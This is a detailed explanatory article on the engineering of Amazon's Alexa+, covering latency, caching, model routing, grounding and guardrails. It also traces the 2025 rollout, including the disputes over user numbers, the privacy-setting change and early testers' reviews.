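Much of the prompt is the same for every request. This part identifies the model as Alexa and lists what customers tend to ask for and which experts are available. Prompt caching stores the results of processing this text, so the model doesn't have to process it again. According to Tran, the feature wasn't available when the work began, and Amazon had to invent it with AWS and the companies that supplied the models. By December 2025 nearly all models offered it.

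The order of the prompt matters because the model's internal result for each token depends on all the tokens before it. Stored work is valid only up to the first token that has changed. If a prompt has 3,000 tokens of fixed instructions followed by 100 tokens about the household and the request, the model can reuse its work on the first 3,000 and process only the last 100. If the prompt opened with the current time, the model would have to process the whole prompt again a minute later.

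Order affects accuracy too. Models give somewhat more weight to instructions near the end of a prompt, which Tran called recency bias. The best order for caching therefore puts the permanent rules first, where they have the least influence. Tran said the team had to consider both effects, but did not describe the compromise.

The engineers also shortened the prompt. A smart lamp may have a long, unique identifier made of letters and numbers. The model doesn't need the exact string, so the software can replace it with something like "L1" and restore the original once the model has finished. Tran called this minification. It also improves caching, because a different identifier in each customer's prompt would prevent the system from reusing earlier work, even for a request like "Alexa, stop" that means the same in every home. But models divide text into tokens in different ways, and an update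 may change how the same model does it, so a substitution may save fewer tokens afterward.

Engineers also shortened the standing instructions, sometimes by asking a language model how to make them clearer in fewer words. Tran called this "instruction tuning," a term that usually means training a model to follow instructions.

### Fewer runs of the model

Tran said the most effective remedy "by far" was to run the model fewer times. Suppose the reminder expert had separate APIs for creating an alert, attaching a camera, making the alert repeat and naming a recipient. The model might need four inference cycles to call them in order. If each cycle took 400 milliseconds, a figure invented for this example, Alexa+ could not confirm anything for 1.6 seconds. If engineers merged the four APIs into one, the model could supply all the details in a single cycle. That cycle might take longer than 400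 milliseconds, because the model would have more to write, but it would take much less than 1.6 seconds.

Merging steps also gives the model fewer chances to choose the wrong API, so it is one of the few changes that can improve both speed and accuracy. But it makes the system less flexible, because engineers have to decide in advance which steps belong together, much as they decided what the original Alexa could do.

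Amazon also fine-tuned the models it got from suppliers, using data based on the requests it expected Alexa customers to make. A specialised model can handle a narrow set of tasks faster than a general one.

### Starting before the choice is certain

Speculative execution saves time by starting work before the final answer is ready. The system sends the same request to two models at once. The smaller one answers sooner but makes more mistakes, and the software starts acting on its answer while the larger one is still running. If the two models agree, the software keeps the work it has already done; otherwise, it discards that work and follows the larger model.

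Here is an example with invented numbers. The small model takes 200 milliseconds to choose an expert and the large one takes 700. The expert then needs 400 milliseconds to look something up.

| Time in milliseconds | The models agree | The models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both models start | Both models start |
| 200 | Small model picks the reminder expert; its lookup starts | Small model picks the calendar expert; its lookup starts |
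| 600 | Lookup finishes | Lookup finishes |
| 700 | Large model also picks reminders; the result is ready | Large model picks reminders; the software discards the calendar result and starts a new lookup |
| 1,100 | | The new lookup finishes |

With the large model alone, every request would take 1,100 milliseconds. If the two models agree nine times out of ten, the average with speculative execution is

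0.9 × 700 + 0.1 × 1,100 = 740 milliseconds

and accuracy stays the same, because the large model always has the final word. Amazon pays for this with computing power. It runs two models on every request, and in one case out of ten it also performs a useless lookup.

Between 200 and 700 milliseconds, the system's guess is unconfirmed, so it has to restrict itself to actions that do no harm if the guess is wrong. It can safely look up a list of cameras, but not unlock a door or send a message, since a message can't be taken back once someone has read it. Tran said that such early calls should be idempotent, free of unintended side effects, or otherwise safe to make or undo. An idempotent action has the same result however many times the software performs it. This prevents duplicates, but an idempotent action can still do harm if the guess is wrong. For example, switching on the wrong bedroom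 light can wake someone, even though repeating the command changes nothing.

The method therefore helps most with requests for information. For "turn on the lights", the system can find the lamp early but should wait for the large model before it switches anything on. People expect the fastest response to commands like this, so Amazon needed a simpler way to handle them.

### Choosing a model, and paying for it

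Tran said that no single model could handle everything Alexa+ does. The engineers first used several because the early models were weak and they wanted to be able to swap them. They then realised they could keep this arrangement in the live system. They swap models through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that offers models from Amazon and other companies. In its launch-day technical account, Amazon says that the routing system matches each request with "the best model for the task at hand", and presents this as its way of balancing accuracy against speed. The two main model families are Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude.

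Many tasks don't need a large language model at all. Tran called using one for "Alexa, stop" overkill. Customers can also email a child's school schedule to Alexa+ and later ask when homework is due. A language model could answer, but the system would have to put the document into the prompt and judge when it was relevant, which adds tokens and delay. Amazon instead uses a smaller machine-learning model built for the job. (One version of the transcript says that this "isn't" such a case, but the sentences around it make sense only if it is.)

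Cost matters as much as speed. Patel watched Alexa+ change the color of some lights and remarked that this was "a lot of data center" for such a job. Panay answered that the system handles simple commands in a simpler way, some of them on the device. The latest Echo devices have AZ3 and AZ3 Pro chips that process speech, sound and images locally, according to AWS's *Next-Generation Personal Assistant*. For harder requests, the system could run every model at once and keep the fastest, cheapest or most accurate answer. Tran pointed out that this uses up expensive processors. He said Amazon combines several methods of choosing, but did not describe them.

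Accounts of how Alexa+ divided work between Nova and Claude conflicted from the start. CNBC's *Amazon's most powerful new Alexa features being powered by Anthropic's AI* (2025) cited two unnamed people who said that Claude was answering the vast majority of customers' questions and had handled the more complex tasks at the New York event. Amazon called the information false, and its spokesperson said that Nova had handled over 70% of conversations in the previous four weeks, "including complex requests". Panay told Patel that about 70% of utterances went to Nova and 30% to Anthropic.

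Amazon's figure is hard to reconcile with the claim about the vast majority of questions. The claim about complex tasks could still be true, because if most requests to Alexa are simple, Nova could handle 70% of them while Claude did most of the difficult work. Amazon said that Nova's share included complex requests but didn't say how many. The count is also ambiguous because one request can pass through several models. The four weeks it covers came before early access began, so the requests came from whoever was testing Alexa+ then.

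Anthropic confirmed that Claude helps power Alexa+ through Bedrock and that the two companies had worked together on it for a year, but it did not say in its announcement how much of the traffic Claude handles. Amazon has a financial reason to prefer its own models. One of CNBC's sources said that Amazon's investment had brought it a certain amount of free Anthropic capacity for 18 months, under a deal that had since expired. In TechRadar's *All your burning Alexa+ questions answered*, Rausch praised Nova's "unbelievable price performance" and said that Amazon always starts with its own technology. In *Daniel Rausch on How Alexa Was Rebuilt for the AI Era* (Heater, 2026), he said that Alexa+ used more than 70 models by 2026, with Amazon's own handling most of the traffic.

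Amazon has never published a list of which models serve which requests, and outsiders can't check the routing. In VentureBeat's *Rebuilding Alexa*, Rausch said he could not say which model was behind a particular response, which VentureBeat took as a hint that the mixing works well. Neither Rausch nor Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, would name the version of Claude, though Krieger said the Claude 3 generation would have struggled to use so many tools at once. He had a newer model to promote, but his remark fits Tran's account of how much help the early models needed.

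### Current facts and household facts

A model's training data ends at some date, so it can't contain last night's baseball score. The prototype that Jassy tried in 2023 made one up. Alexa+ uses retrieval-augmented generation, a form of grounding in which software searches a reliable source for relevant material and adds it to the prompt. The model then writes its answer from that text. Rausch told TechRadar that the models use "information experts" to gather such facts.

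Amazon said it had more than 200 news outlets besides the large ones it named at the launch. The company didn't explain how Alexa+ chooses between outlets that disagree. Grounding in the household works the same way, but uses a list of the family's actual speakers instead of news articles.

Grounding makes the model less likely to make up facts but can't fully prevent it, because the model still has to pick out the right fact and state it correctly. Futurism reported that testers later heard wrong answers about things as easy to look up as ticket prices. Grounding also slows the response, because the search has to finish before the model can answer and the results make the prompt longer.

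Tran said that Amazon's team didn't trust what went into the models or what came out, so it placed guardrails, which are separate programs that block unsafe material, at many points. Rausch told Heater that in one outside test, Alexa never changed the facts of a news story when testers tried to make it do so, while two rival chatbots often did. He credited systems like these guardrails for the result, but he named neither the test nor the rivals and allowed that Alexa might do worse in other tests.

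### When a company has no API

Many companies have no API that outsiders can use, or have one that doesn't cover everything a customer might want. Rausch told VentureBeat that Alexa+ can deal with other services by calling an API, navigating a website or app, or exchanging messages with another company's AI agent, even one built on a different model. Alexa+ used a website for the oven repair in New York.

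Software that navigates a website repeatedly examines the page, decides what to click or type, and does it. Each decision can be wrong, and a task may require many. If a booking takes ten steps and the software gets each one right 99% of the time, about 90% of bookings succeed. These numbers are again invented, because Amazon has published no success rate. A website can also change its layout without warning, while companies normally give notice before they change an API.

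Delay matters less when Alexa+ arranges an appliance repair than when it turns on a lamp, because the user doesn't need to wait by the speaker. Alexa+ can acknowledge the request at once and finish it in the background. Reliability is the harder problem. Amazon says one of the basic challenges of such agents is that they can produce different outputs from identical inputs. It sells a service for building agents, Nova Act, and trains the service's model together with the software that controls its tools, hoping to make the results more predictable.

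### Reliable, but not robotic

The original Alexa was predictable even in its jokes, which comedy writers had helped to prepare. A language model instead calculates the probability of each possible next token at each step, and the software either picks the most likely one or draws one at random according to those probabilities. Always picking the most likely token gives consistent but rather dull answers. Random draws make the answers livelier, but an unusual choice can be a mistake.

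Tran rejected any compromise on tasks involving lights or tickets, and considered it unacceptable to play the right music on the right speaker only "most of the time". But as the team tuned the system for accuracy and speed, Alexa+ became "more and more robotic", and the engineers had to reverse some of their work to restore its character. They wanted "turn on the lights" to have the same effect every time, but in response to "I'm bored", Alexa+ might offer music one day and return to an earlier conversation about travel on another. Tran did not say which settings they changed.

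Jennifer Pattison Tuohy of The Verge later argued that tuning alone can't resolve this conflict. "LLMs aren't designed to be predictable," Futurism quotes her as writing, and people want predictability when they control their homes. Amazon's design answers part of her objection, because ordinary code carries out the action once the model has chosen an API and filled in its blanks. But the model still makes those choices, so the design can't guarantee that Alexa+ will meet Tran's standard that it has "got to work all the time".

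Personality also adds to the delay, because jokes add output tokens to generate. Rausch told TechRadar that Amazon made replies shorter on speakers than on screens, and that it had deliberately lengthened them on the large Echo Shows at the unveiling. The demonstrations were therefore a poor guide to what most Echo owners would hear.

Amazon also had to give many different models one character. It says it optimises each of them to reflect Alexa's personality. Even so, Krieger told Patel that he could sometimes tell when Claude was speaking, though he thought nobody else would notice.

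Amazon was also testing how much personality Alexa+ should have. A Fortune (2025) reporter was astonished when Alexa+ suggested unplugging the Echo to fix a fault with Spotify and gave a reply that amounted to "It's your problem not mine". Panay seemed intrigued when he heard about it. "We're testing a few of the boundaries," he said, adding that people want a little personality in an assistant. Amazon later let customers choose a style, from brief to sassy. Rausch told Heater that over 90% of customers who pick a style keep it, though some may never have gone back to the settings.

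## March to May 2025: the first invitations, the missing features and the search for users

Amazon opened early access on Monday, 31 March 2025. According to Android Authority's *Alexa Plus makes an Apple Intelligence-esque debut with numerous missing features* (2025), a spokesperson said that only a "small number" of customers would get Alexa+ at first, and owners of the larger Echo Show models got access first. By mid-May, Amazon put the number of users in the hundreds of thousands, but journalists who looked for them had found almost none.

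Once an invited customer activated Alexa+ on one device, the other compatible devices in the home switched over too. Customers could leave early access at any time. In a list of questions and answers, which Thurrott's *Alexa+ Launches in Early Access in the US* summarises, Amazon promised that existing routines would keep working. Customers would also be able to start a routine on a monthly or yearly schedule, or when the weather changed. As employees had expected in 2024, Alexa+ would support only a fraction of skills, the add-ons from outside companies, and Amazon would choose which ones by how much people used them.

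### What worked on the first day

The Washington Post's *Amazon’s AI assistant Alexa+ launches with some missing features* describes internal Amazon documents that give the best account of the product's state on 31 March. Android Authority's list of missing features adds shopping lists and orders from stores. Engadget's *Alexa+ is out, but missing a lot of features* also drew on Amazon's sign-up page to report what did work.

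| Feature | State on 31 March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Ordering an Uber | Available |
| Advice on what to cook | Available |
| Identifying objects and drafting emails | Available |
| Reading and summarising uploaded documents | Available, but customers could not delete the files |
| Ordering from Grubhub by talking about what one would like to eat | Not yet available |
| Recognising family members by sight and reminding them of chores | Not yet available |
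| Suggesting gifts | Not yet available |
| Making up stories for children | Not yet available |
| Building shopping lists and ordering from stores | Not yet available |
| Chatting in a web browser | Not yet available |
| Alexa+ on Fire TV and the Echo Spot alarm clock | Not yet available |

Amazon expected some of the missing features to take two months, until the end of May, and others to take longer. The Post did not give a date for each feature. Web chat, which Amazon's staff called "Metis", did not reach all early access customers until about nine months after the launch.

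According to the documents, ordering from Grubhub and recognising family members did not yet meet Amazon's standards for a public release. Engadget applied this explanation to the whole list, but the Post did not say specifically why gift ideas and children's stories were delayed.

Alexa+ could book an Uber but couldn't order a takeaway, although both tasks involve an outside company. An Uber ride needs little more than a starting point and a destination. A takeaway order that begins with "I feel like something spicy" needs a restaurant, dishes, sizes and extras, and the language model can get any of them wrong. These extra chances for error may explain the difference, but Amazon hasn't confirmed this.

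How Amazon presented a feature in February was a fair guide to whether it was ready. On the first day, customers could order an Uber, as Rausch had done live, and ask about stored documents, as Segal had. They did not get the children's stories, which Amazon had shown only on film, or the grocery order, which it had introduced as a future feature.

### Documents that customers could not delete

Customers could give Alexa+ an instruction manual, a legal contract or emails from a child's school and ask questions about them. Amazon knew that customers who tried to delete one of these files would get an error message that "deletion of attachments is not yet supported".

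Amazon's support staff could delete the file if a customer asked, but they were told in internal emails to warn customers that this would not erase all the associated data. They were not to say "this will permanently delete the file", or to promise that nobody else in the home could find the information in it.

That last instruction suggests what the associated data was. Software that answers questions about a document often stores more than the original file, such as extracts, a summary, or dates copied into a calendar. If Alexa+ did the same, deleting a contract would leave some of its contents behind, and another member of the household might still ask about them. The Post's report doesn't describe how the data was stored, so this is only a likely explanation.

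Amazon expected to fix the fault within a few weeks and declined to comment on the story in the Post, which Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owns. The instructions to staff were honest, but customers who didn't contact support could upload a contract without learning that they couldn't delete it. Panay had said in February that Amazon would hold back any feature until it was certain to work. The company did hold back Grubhub orders, but it released a feature for private documents before customers could delete them.

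### The end of a privacy setting

On 14 March, three days before early access began, Amazon emailed customers who had switched on an option called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". The email, with the subject line "Upcoming change to your Alexa Settings", announced that Amazon would withdraw the option on 28 March, which would reduce these customers' control over their data.

With the option on, an Echo converted speech to text on the device, sent the text to Amazon's servers and deleted the audio. TechRadar's *No, Amazon isn't changing how all Echos process your voice requests* points out that Amazon therefore always received the words of a request.

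Few people had the option. An Associated Press report carried by Newsday named three devices that offered it: the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15. It was open only to US customers whose devices were set to English, and Amazon said that less than 0.03% of customers used it. If Amazon was counting the roughly 40 million active Echo users implied by its 2024 documents, that would be fewer than 12,000 people.

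The list of devices is slightly uncertain. Consumer Action Taskforce's *Amazon Echo changes terms of voice usage* (2025), a page on a consumer-rights wiki, cites an Amazon help page that named the fourth-generation Echo, which is larger than the Echo Dot. Amazon's page is probably the more reliable source. According to the wiki, older or less powerful Echoes could also use one of the three devices to process their audio, so the option may have covered more speakers than the press reports suggested.

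Amazon said in its email that it was adding generative AI features that "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". It would automatically switch customers who did nothing to the "Don't save recordings" setting. Amazon would then receive, process and delete their audio, and also delete any recordings it had saved earlier. This setting disabled voice ID, which lets Alexa recognise who is speaking and adapt its answers, so anyone who wanted to keep voice ID had to let Amazon save recordings.

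The reason Amazon gave is sound for the language models. Malwarebytes' *Amazon disables privacy option* (2025) explains that an Echo doesn't have the processing power for these AI features. It is less clear why Amazon needed the audio. The three devices could already produce a transcript, and Alexa+ turns speech into text before it passes a request to a language model. TechRadar suggested that Alexa+ might also need to hear a person's tone of voice. Amazon may also have wanted to avoid the cost of maintaining a separate system for so few customers. It hinted at this when it told reporters it was focusing on the privacy tools "that our customers use most".

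Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* objected that the change also applied to people who didn't want Alexa+. This is a strong objection, because the original Alexa had worked well from transcripts. But the article exaggerates in saying that the change affected all Echo owners, since most Echoes had always sent their audio to Amazon.

Other critics pointed to Amazon's record. In 2019 Bloomberg reported that some employees listened to about 1,000 Alexa recordings in a shift. In 2023 Amazon paid $25 million to settle a case over its handling of children's voice recordings. That year it disclosed that it used Alexa recordings to train its AI, and Gizmodo's *Amazon Will Listen to All Your Voice Recordings If You Use Alexa+* noted that Amazon had not made clear whether it still did. In the March email, Amazon gave the processing of requests as the reason for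 the change. The passage Gizmodo quoted did not mention training.

Umar Iqbal, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, had studied how Amazon uses people's conversations with its speakers to target ads. He accepted that large AI models have to run in the cloud, but told WashU, the university's news service, that "the lack of transparency results in a lack of trust". He thought Apple gave its customers more control over what left their devices.

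The change on 28 March affected almost no one except the few people who had chosen the option. They lost a protection that a promise to delete recordings cannot fully replace, because nobody can steal or misuse a recording that Amazon never receives.

### Jassy's 100,000 users

Amazon gave its first user figure on its first-quarter earnings call on 1 May. An analyst asked how Amazon would get people to use Alexa for more complex tasks, and Andy Jassy replied that Alexa+ had "over 100,000 users, with more rolling out in the coming months", according to the transcript in Amazon's *AMZN Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). He called the response from customers "very, very positive".

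Outlook Business' *Amazon’s Alexa+ Rolled Out to 100,000 Users, CEO Andy Jassy Reveals* (2025) compared the 100,000 users with the 600 million Alexa devices in use. This comparison understates the reach of Alexa+, because one person may own several devices. The 100,000 users were 0.25% of about 40 million active Echo users, so Alexa+ was still a small trial after a month.

Jassy said that people would need "a little bit of rewiring" to get the most out of Alexa+. He had been using test versions for several months, and it had taken him a while to stop repeating the wake word. He also described asking Alexa, in one request, to prepare the house for dinner guests by opening the shades, turning on the outside lights, raising the temperature by five degrees and choosing mellow music.

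Earlier in the call, Jassy had been much less enthusiastic about AI agents in general. He said the technology for building them was still "quite primitive" and needed constant human supervision. He also called it "inaccurate", according to Outlook Business, though the transcript has "accurate", an obvious slip. He said the best agents were 30% to 60% accurate on tasks with several steps, and that Amazon wanted to raise this to more than 90%.

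Jassy made these remarks while introducing Nova Act, Amazon's service for building agents, and the 90% was his target for that service. He had just described Alexa+ as the first agent of its kind that could take action, but he gave no accuracy figure for it on the call. Some reports nevertheless applied the remarks to Alexa+ itself. TechRadar's *Alexa+ rollout hits major milestone*, for example, used the word "primitive" in its headline.

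The range he gave is still useful, because it shows how reliable each step has to be. Suppose a task on a website takes ten steps and the agent has the same chance of getting each one right:

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 89% | about 31% |
| 95% | about 60% |
| 99% | about 90% |

An agent that makes a mistake in one step out of 20 is therefore at the top of Jassy's range. To reach his target, it would have to make a mistake in only about one step out of 100. Nova Act lets developers break a long task into small commands, such as "search" or "checkout", and attach precise instructions to them. Jassy's example was an instruction not to accept the extra insurance that a website offers.

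Jassy's remark about supervision also fits poorly with Rausch's statement at the New York event that a true agent doesn't need babysitting. Rausch was describing what Alexa+ was supposed to do, while Jassy was describing the state of the technology nine weeks later. Alexa+ may have been better than the average agent, as Jassy implied, but he offered investors only his own experience as evidence.

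### Reuters looks for a user

In mid-May 2025, more than six weeks after early access began, Reuters tried to find people who were using Alexa+. Owners of products like this normally post videos and complaints online within days. The first Echo was announced in November 2014 and went on sale within weeks, and customers were discussing it in public by December.

Reuters reporters looked for Alexa+ users on dozens of news sites, YouTube, TikTok, X, Bluesky, Instagram, Facebook and Twitch, and read reviews of Echo devices on Amazon's site. Reuters' *Alexa+, tell me where you are* reports that they found only two people who said they had used the service, both on Reddit. Neither provided hard evidence, and Reuters could not confirm their identities.

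Avi Greengart, an analyst at the research firm Techsponential who had attended the New York event, said of Alexa+, "There seems to be no-one who actually has it." He thought Amazon had announced a nearly ready product and then found the remaining work harder than it expected. Americus Reed, a marketing professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said the long gap after the announcement made Amazon "look like they are worried about something".

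Amazon told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of customers had access. Some were employees and their families, but "the overwhelming majority" were customers who had asked to join. The company said it did not require anyone to sign a nondisclosure agreement. But it declined to put Reuters in touch with any users and didn't explain why there were no public reviews that anyone could verify. As evidence that people were using Alexa+, it pointed to an April TechRadar article based on an anonymous Reddit post that had since disappeared.

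Amazon's tone hardened after the Reuters story came out. Spokesperson Eric Sveum called it "simply wrong" to say that Alexa+ wasn't available to customers, according to The Verge's *Amazon claims its ‘constantly inviting’ new customers to Alexa Plus*. The Verge pointed out that Reuters had not said that. Sveum also supplied a picture of the invitation email, but it didn't show how many invitations Amazon had sent.

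A TechRadar writer then asked more than a dozen heavy Alexa users around the country, and none of them had Alexa+. Lance Ulanoff, the TechRadar editor who had spoken to Alexa+ in New York, was still waiting for it at home, though his Alexa had been telling him for weeks that he was on the early access list. In TechRadar's *The curious case of the missing Alexa+ users*, an Amazon spokesperson compared early access with the company's earlier invitation programmes and said "we scale as we learn".

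Amazon emailed invitations to a new group of customers on the Friday that Reuters published its story, as Engadget's *Amazon rolls out Alexa+ to more Early Access users* reported the next day. The timing may be a coincidence, since Amazon had always said it would admit people in waves.

### What an empty search can show

TechRadar's check is weak evidence. Suppose that 200,000 people had access, the lowest number that fits "hundreds of thousands". That would be 0.5% of about 40 million active users. If someone picked 12 of those users at random, the chance that none of them had Alexa+ would be

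0.995¹² ≈ 0.94

so the result is just what Amazon's figure would lead one to expect. Heavy users may have been likelier to sign up and to own a large Echo Show. But even if they were ten times as likely as other people to have access, the chance of finding nobody would still be about 54%.

The Reuters search is harder to dismiss because it covered much of the public internet. If there were 200,000 users and only one in 1,000 had posted something recognisable about Alexa+, there would have been 200 people to find, but Reuters found two. Early access customers had also asked to join, and people who sign up to test a new gadget are surely more likely than most to talk about it.

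The simplest way to reconcile the search with Amazon's figure is that most users were very new. Amazon had reported just over 100,000 on 1 May, so if the later figure was right, roughly half or more of the users had joined in the previous two weeks. The figure could also include people who had received an invitation and never acted on it, because Amazon's statements to Reuters and The Verge referred to customers who "have access". Engadget wrote that hundreds of thousands had "tried out" Alexa+, a stronger claim than the one in Amazon's published quotations.

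Reuters's search could have missed people. Some Echo owners discuss their devices in private Facebook groups, and many would write "Alexa" when they meant Alexa+. Reuters also wanted proof of identity, which anonymous posters seldom give, so it could have found users it was unable to verify.

For these reasons, the search couldn't show that Amazon had invented its customers, and Reuters didn't claim that Amazon had. But the search does make it unlikely that hundreds of thousands of people had been actively using Alexa+ for weeks. Amazon could have removed much of the doubt by introducing a reporter to one willing customer. It is hard to explain why Amazon refused, especially since no contract prevented customers from talking.

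In June, The Verge's *More than a million people now have Alexa Plus* pointed to recent posts from users on Reddit and Facebook, although nobody on The Verge's own staff had access yet. The posts make it much more likely that Amazon was telling the truth about admitting customers, but they can't confirm how many had access in May, and every figure from these months comes from Amazon.

### Why the start was slow

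Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Alexa+ was slow to answer some questions, occasionally gave inaccurate or made-up information, and was expensive to run. Reuters did not name its sources or publish any measurements.

The complaint about speed has the most support. Amazon employees had called latency a critical problem in November 2024, and Tran later confirmed that the accurate version of the system had been very slow. In July 2025, Fortune also listed slow responses among the causes of the delay. The complaint about false answers is believable too, but it explains less about the pace of the rollout, because every language model makes some things up and rival companies had released theirs anyway.

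Amazon had a financial reason to be careful even when Alexa+ worked well. Alexa+ cost more to run than the original Alexa, and during early access new users added to the computing bill without paying a subscription. The extra expense was presumably small for Amazon with 100,000 users, but it would be much larger with tens of millions, even if they made only simple requests such as switching on their lights.

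The missing features probably mattered less, since Amazon had admitted people without them. The sources' complaints also don't contradict Amazon's explanation, because a company that admits customers gradually has good reason to hold back the next invitations if the first customers find the answers too slow, until it has fixed the problem. Amazon denied that anything unusual was happening and told TechRadar that it expected Alexa+ to reach millions of customers "over the coming month".

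## June to September 2025: from one million users to millions, and what testers found

In May Amazon expected Alexa+ to reach millions of customers "over the coming month". By 12 June more than one million people had access, Amazon spokesperson Eric Sveum told The Verge. That was about ten times the number Jassy had given investors on 1 May, and 2.5% of the roughly 40 million active Echo users.

After that, Amazon stopped giving comparable numbers. Amazon (2025) listed an expansion to "millions of customers" among its second-quarter achievements, and Jassy repeated the claim on the earnings call at the end of July, according to Customer Experience Dive (2025). "Millions" could mean two million or twenty million. Amazon also switched between counting customers, homes and people with access, and did not publish how many of them were using the new assistant.

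The rollout must have slowed during the summer. The number of users had grown tenfold in six weeks, doubling about every 13 days. At that pace, all 40 million would have had Alexa+ by mid-August, but GeekWire's Todd Bishop, in *Alexa in the real world*, still described a waitlist around the start of September.

BusinessGhana's *Over a million people now have access to the gen AI-powered Alexa*, a reprint from TechCrunch, reports that the invitations went to people who had signed up to test the service. Owners of the larger Echo Shows kept their priority, and Thurrott's *Alexa+ is Now Available for Over 1 Million Testers in the US* (2025) notes that new buyers now got priority too. Panay made access sound easier in mid-2025, when he said that people who wanted Alexa+ "can ask for it and get it". Lance Ulanoff, who quotes him in *'It's astonishing to watch the usage patterns' on Alexa+*, took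 this to mean any Prime member.

### What Amazon promised for the summer

Sveum told The Verge in June that Amazon would make Alexa+ "even more broadly available over the summer". Amazon kept this loosely worded promise just by sending more invitations, and the summer ended without a general release. Engadget's *Alexa+ at Amazon's 2025 event* (2025) reported at the end of September that even Amazon's newest Echo devices would come with "early access".

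Panay gave a firmer date when Ulanoff asked what to expect from the rest of 2025, answering, "we're going to release Alexa+ to everyone". Amazon (2026) announced general availability in the United States in February, missing that target by about five weeks. It missed the target by more in other countries.

Sveum also said that nearly 90% of the features announced in February were live. He named eight that were not:

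- jumping to a favourite scene on Fire TV
- ordering groceries by voice
- ordering from Grubhub
- booking a spa visit
- suggesting gifts
- personal reminders and routines for family members
- creating songs
- using Alexa+ in a web browser

If that list was complete, Amazon was counting roughly 75 features, with a spa booking and the entire web version counted as one each. At least five of the eight had already been missing on 31 March, when Amazon expected to add some of the missing features by the end of May. Sveum now said they would arrive "over the coming weeks and months". In August the setup screens still listed Grubhub and the salon-booking service Vagaro as future additions, according to BusinessGhana's *First impressions of Alexa, Amazon's upgraded AI powered digital assistant* (2025), a reprint of a TechCrunch test. Bishop reported that the web version was also late.

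Panay had a reasonable argument for going slowly. He told Ulanoff that a company with a new chatbot starts from zero, whereas Amazon was updating devices in people's homes and replacing something that hundreds of millions already used. His rule for such an update was "just don't break it". Sometimes he wanted to turn Alexa+ on for everybody, but then thought better of it. He denied that the caution was putting Amazon behind its competitors, saying that people who had Alexa+ were using it and shopping with it more. His rule is a good standard for judging the tests that outsiders published that summer, since most of the testers had used the original Alexa for years.

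### The testers

Fortune's Jason Del Rey (2025) cautioned in *Is a ‘pretty good’ Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback* that he was giving a first impression, not a formal review. His family had used the original Alexa regularly until it seemed to get worse and they lost patience. Carolina Milanesi (2025) wrote the most favourable account, *Alexa+ Early Access*, for the analyst firm Creative Strategies. Daniel Wroclawski (2025) tested Alexa+ for Consumer Reports in *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed*. He had been moving his smart home away from Alexa because of its bugs.

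Jennifer Pattison Tuohy's *24 hours with Alexa Plus* describes her first day with the assistant for The Verge. She published a harsher review in late September, which M.G. Siegler quotes at length in *Grading Alexa+ on a Curve*. The Star's *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?* (2025) reprints a test from the New York Times, whose writer got access by buying an Echo Show 8. The Times disclosed that it had recently licensed its articles to Amazon for use in Alexa+, but the deal evidently didn't soften the verdict. Engadget's *Alexa+ preview*, TechRadar's *I've spent a week with Alexa+ early access* and Tom's Guide's *I spent the last two weeks testing Alexa+* report longer trials.

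| Date | Tester | Device | Length | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Milanesi | Not specified | Several weeks | "a significant evolution in voice AI" |
| June 2025 | TechRadar | Large Echo Show | One week | "Not fully baked, but still smells yummy" |
| Mid-2025 | Engadget | Echo Show 15, phone app | Several weeks | "a half-hearted shrug" |
| Mid-2025 | Tom's Guide | Echo Show 15 and 5 | Two weeks | "a big leap forward" in the home |
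| July 2025 | Tuohy | Echo Show 21 and 8 | One day | "I'm impressed, but I found a few flaws" |
| July 2025 | Del Rey | 8-inch Echo Show | A few weeks | "pretty good" |
| August 2025 | New York Times, in The Star | Echo Show 8 | Not specified | "too buggy and unreliable for me to recommend" |
| August 2025 | TechCrunch, in BusinessGhana | Echo Spot | Not specified | "very much like a beta product" |
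| About 1 September 2025 | Bishop | Phone app, home devices | Not specified | "uneven" |
| Late September 2025 | Tuohy, quoted by Siegler | Not specified | A few months | "still clearly a work in progress" |
| From October 2025 | Wroclawski | First-generation Echo Show 15 | Several weeks | "a much better assistant, but it's far from perfect" |

### Conversation

All of these testers found Alexa+ easier to talk to than the original Alexa. They could ramble, change their minds mid-sentence and ask follow-up questions without repeating the wake word. The improvement was perhaps clearest with Wroclawski's five-year-old son, who says "um", pauses and repeats words. The original Alexa regularly failed to understand him, but Alexa+ understood him almost every time and answered at length, with pictures and videos.

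Alexa+ did less well against other AI assistants. Del Rey didn't think it surpassed the voice modes of ChatGPT and Perplexity, and the Times writer found it lagged behind ChatGPT's. Wroclawski thought its general knowledge was as good as the chatbots'. Milanesi preferred it to Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini, but because of its personality.

Alexa+ often misjudged when a person had finished speaking. Del Rey had to say its name again after what he considered a normal pause. Two testers had this trouble when storing a Delta frequent flyer number. In June, TechRadar's tester needed at least four attempts because Alexa+ kept interrupting before the number was complete. In August, Alexa+ told TechCrunch's tester that it had saved the number as soon as she opened her mouth. Once it had saved the actual digits, it read them back as one large number, starting with "Six hundred fifty-two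 million."

Testers who asked Alexa+ to change how it spoke got mixed results. Milanesi told it that it apologised too much, and its answers became shorter and more confident. Engadget's reviewer asked it to be less verbose; it agreed, but still wished her a good day whenever she thanked it for the weather forecast. When Del Rey asked it to speak more slowly so that he could take notes, it claimed to have slowed down but spoke much faster. He needed several minutes to get it back to normal.

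Alexa+'s memory was just as uneven. Engadget's reviewer asked about the price of her usual Uber ride most mornings for weeks, and each time Alexa+ asked for the pickup point and destination again. It gave Wroclawski his mother's apple pie recipe perfectly from a photograph, but two weeks later it could find the recipe only after extra prompting.

### Smart home

The biggest practical improvement was that Alexa+ could handle several orders at once. Tuohy asked it to turn off the hallway lights, set the upstairs thermostat to 78 degrees and start the vacuum in the kitchen, and it did all three. Wroclawski could ask for "the light over the sink" without remembering the lamp's official name. When he said the bathroom was really damp, Alexa+ turned on the exhaust fan.

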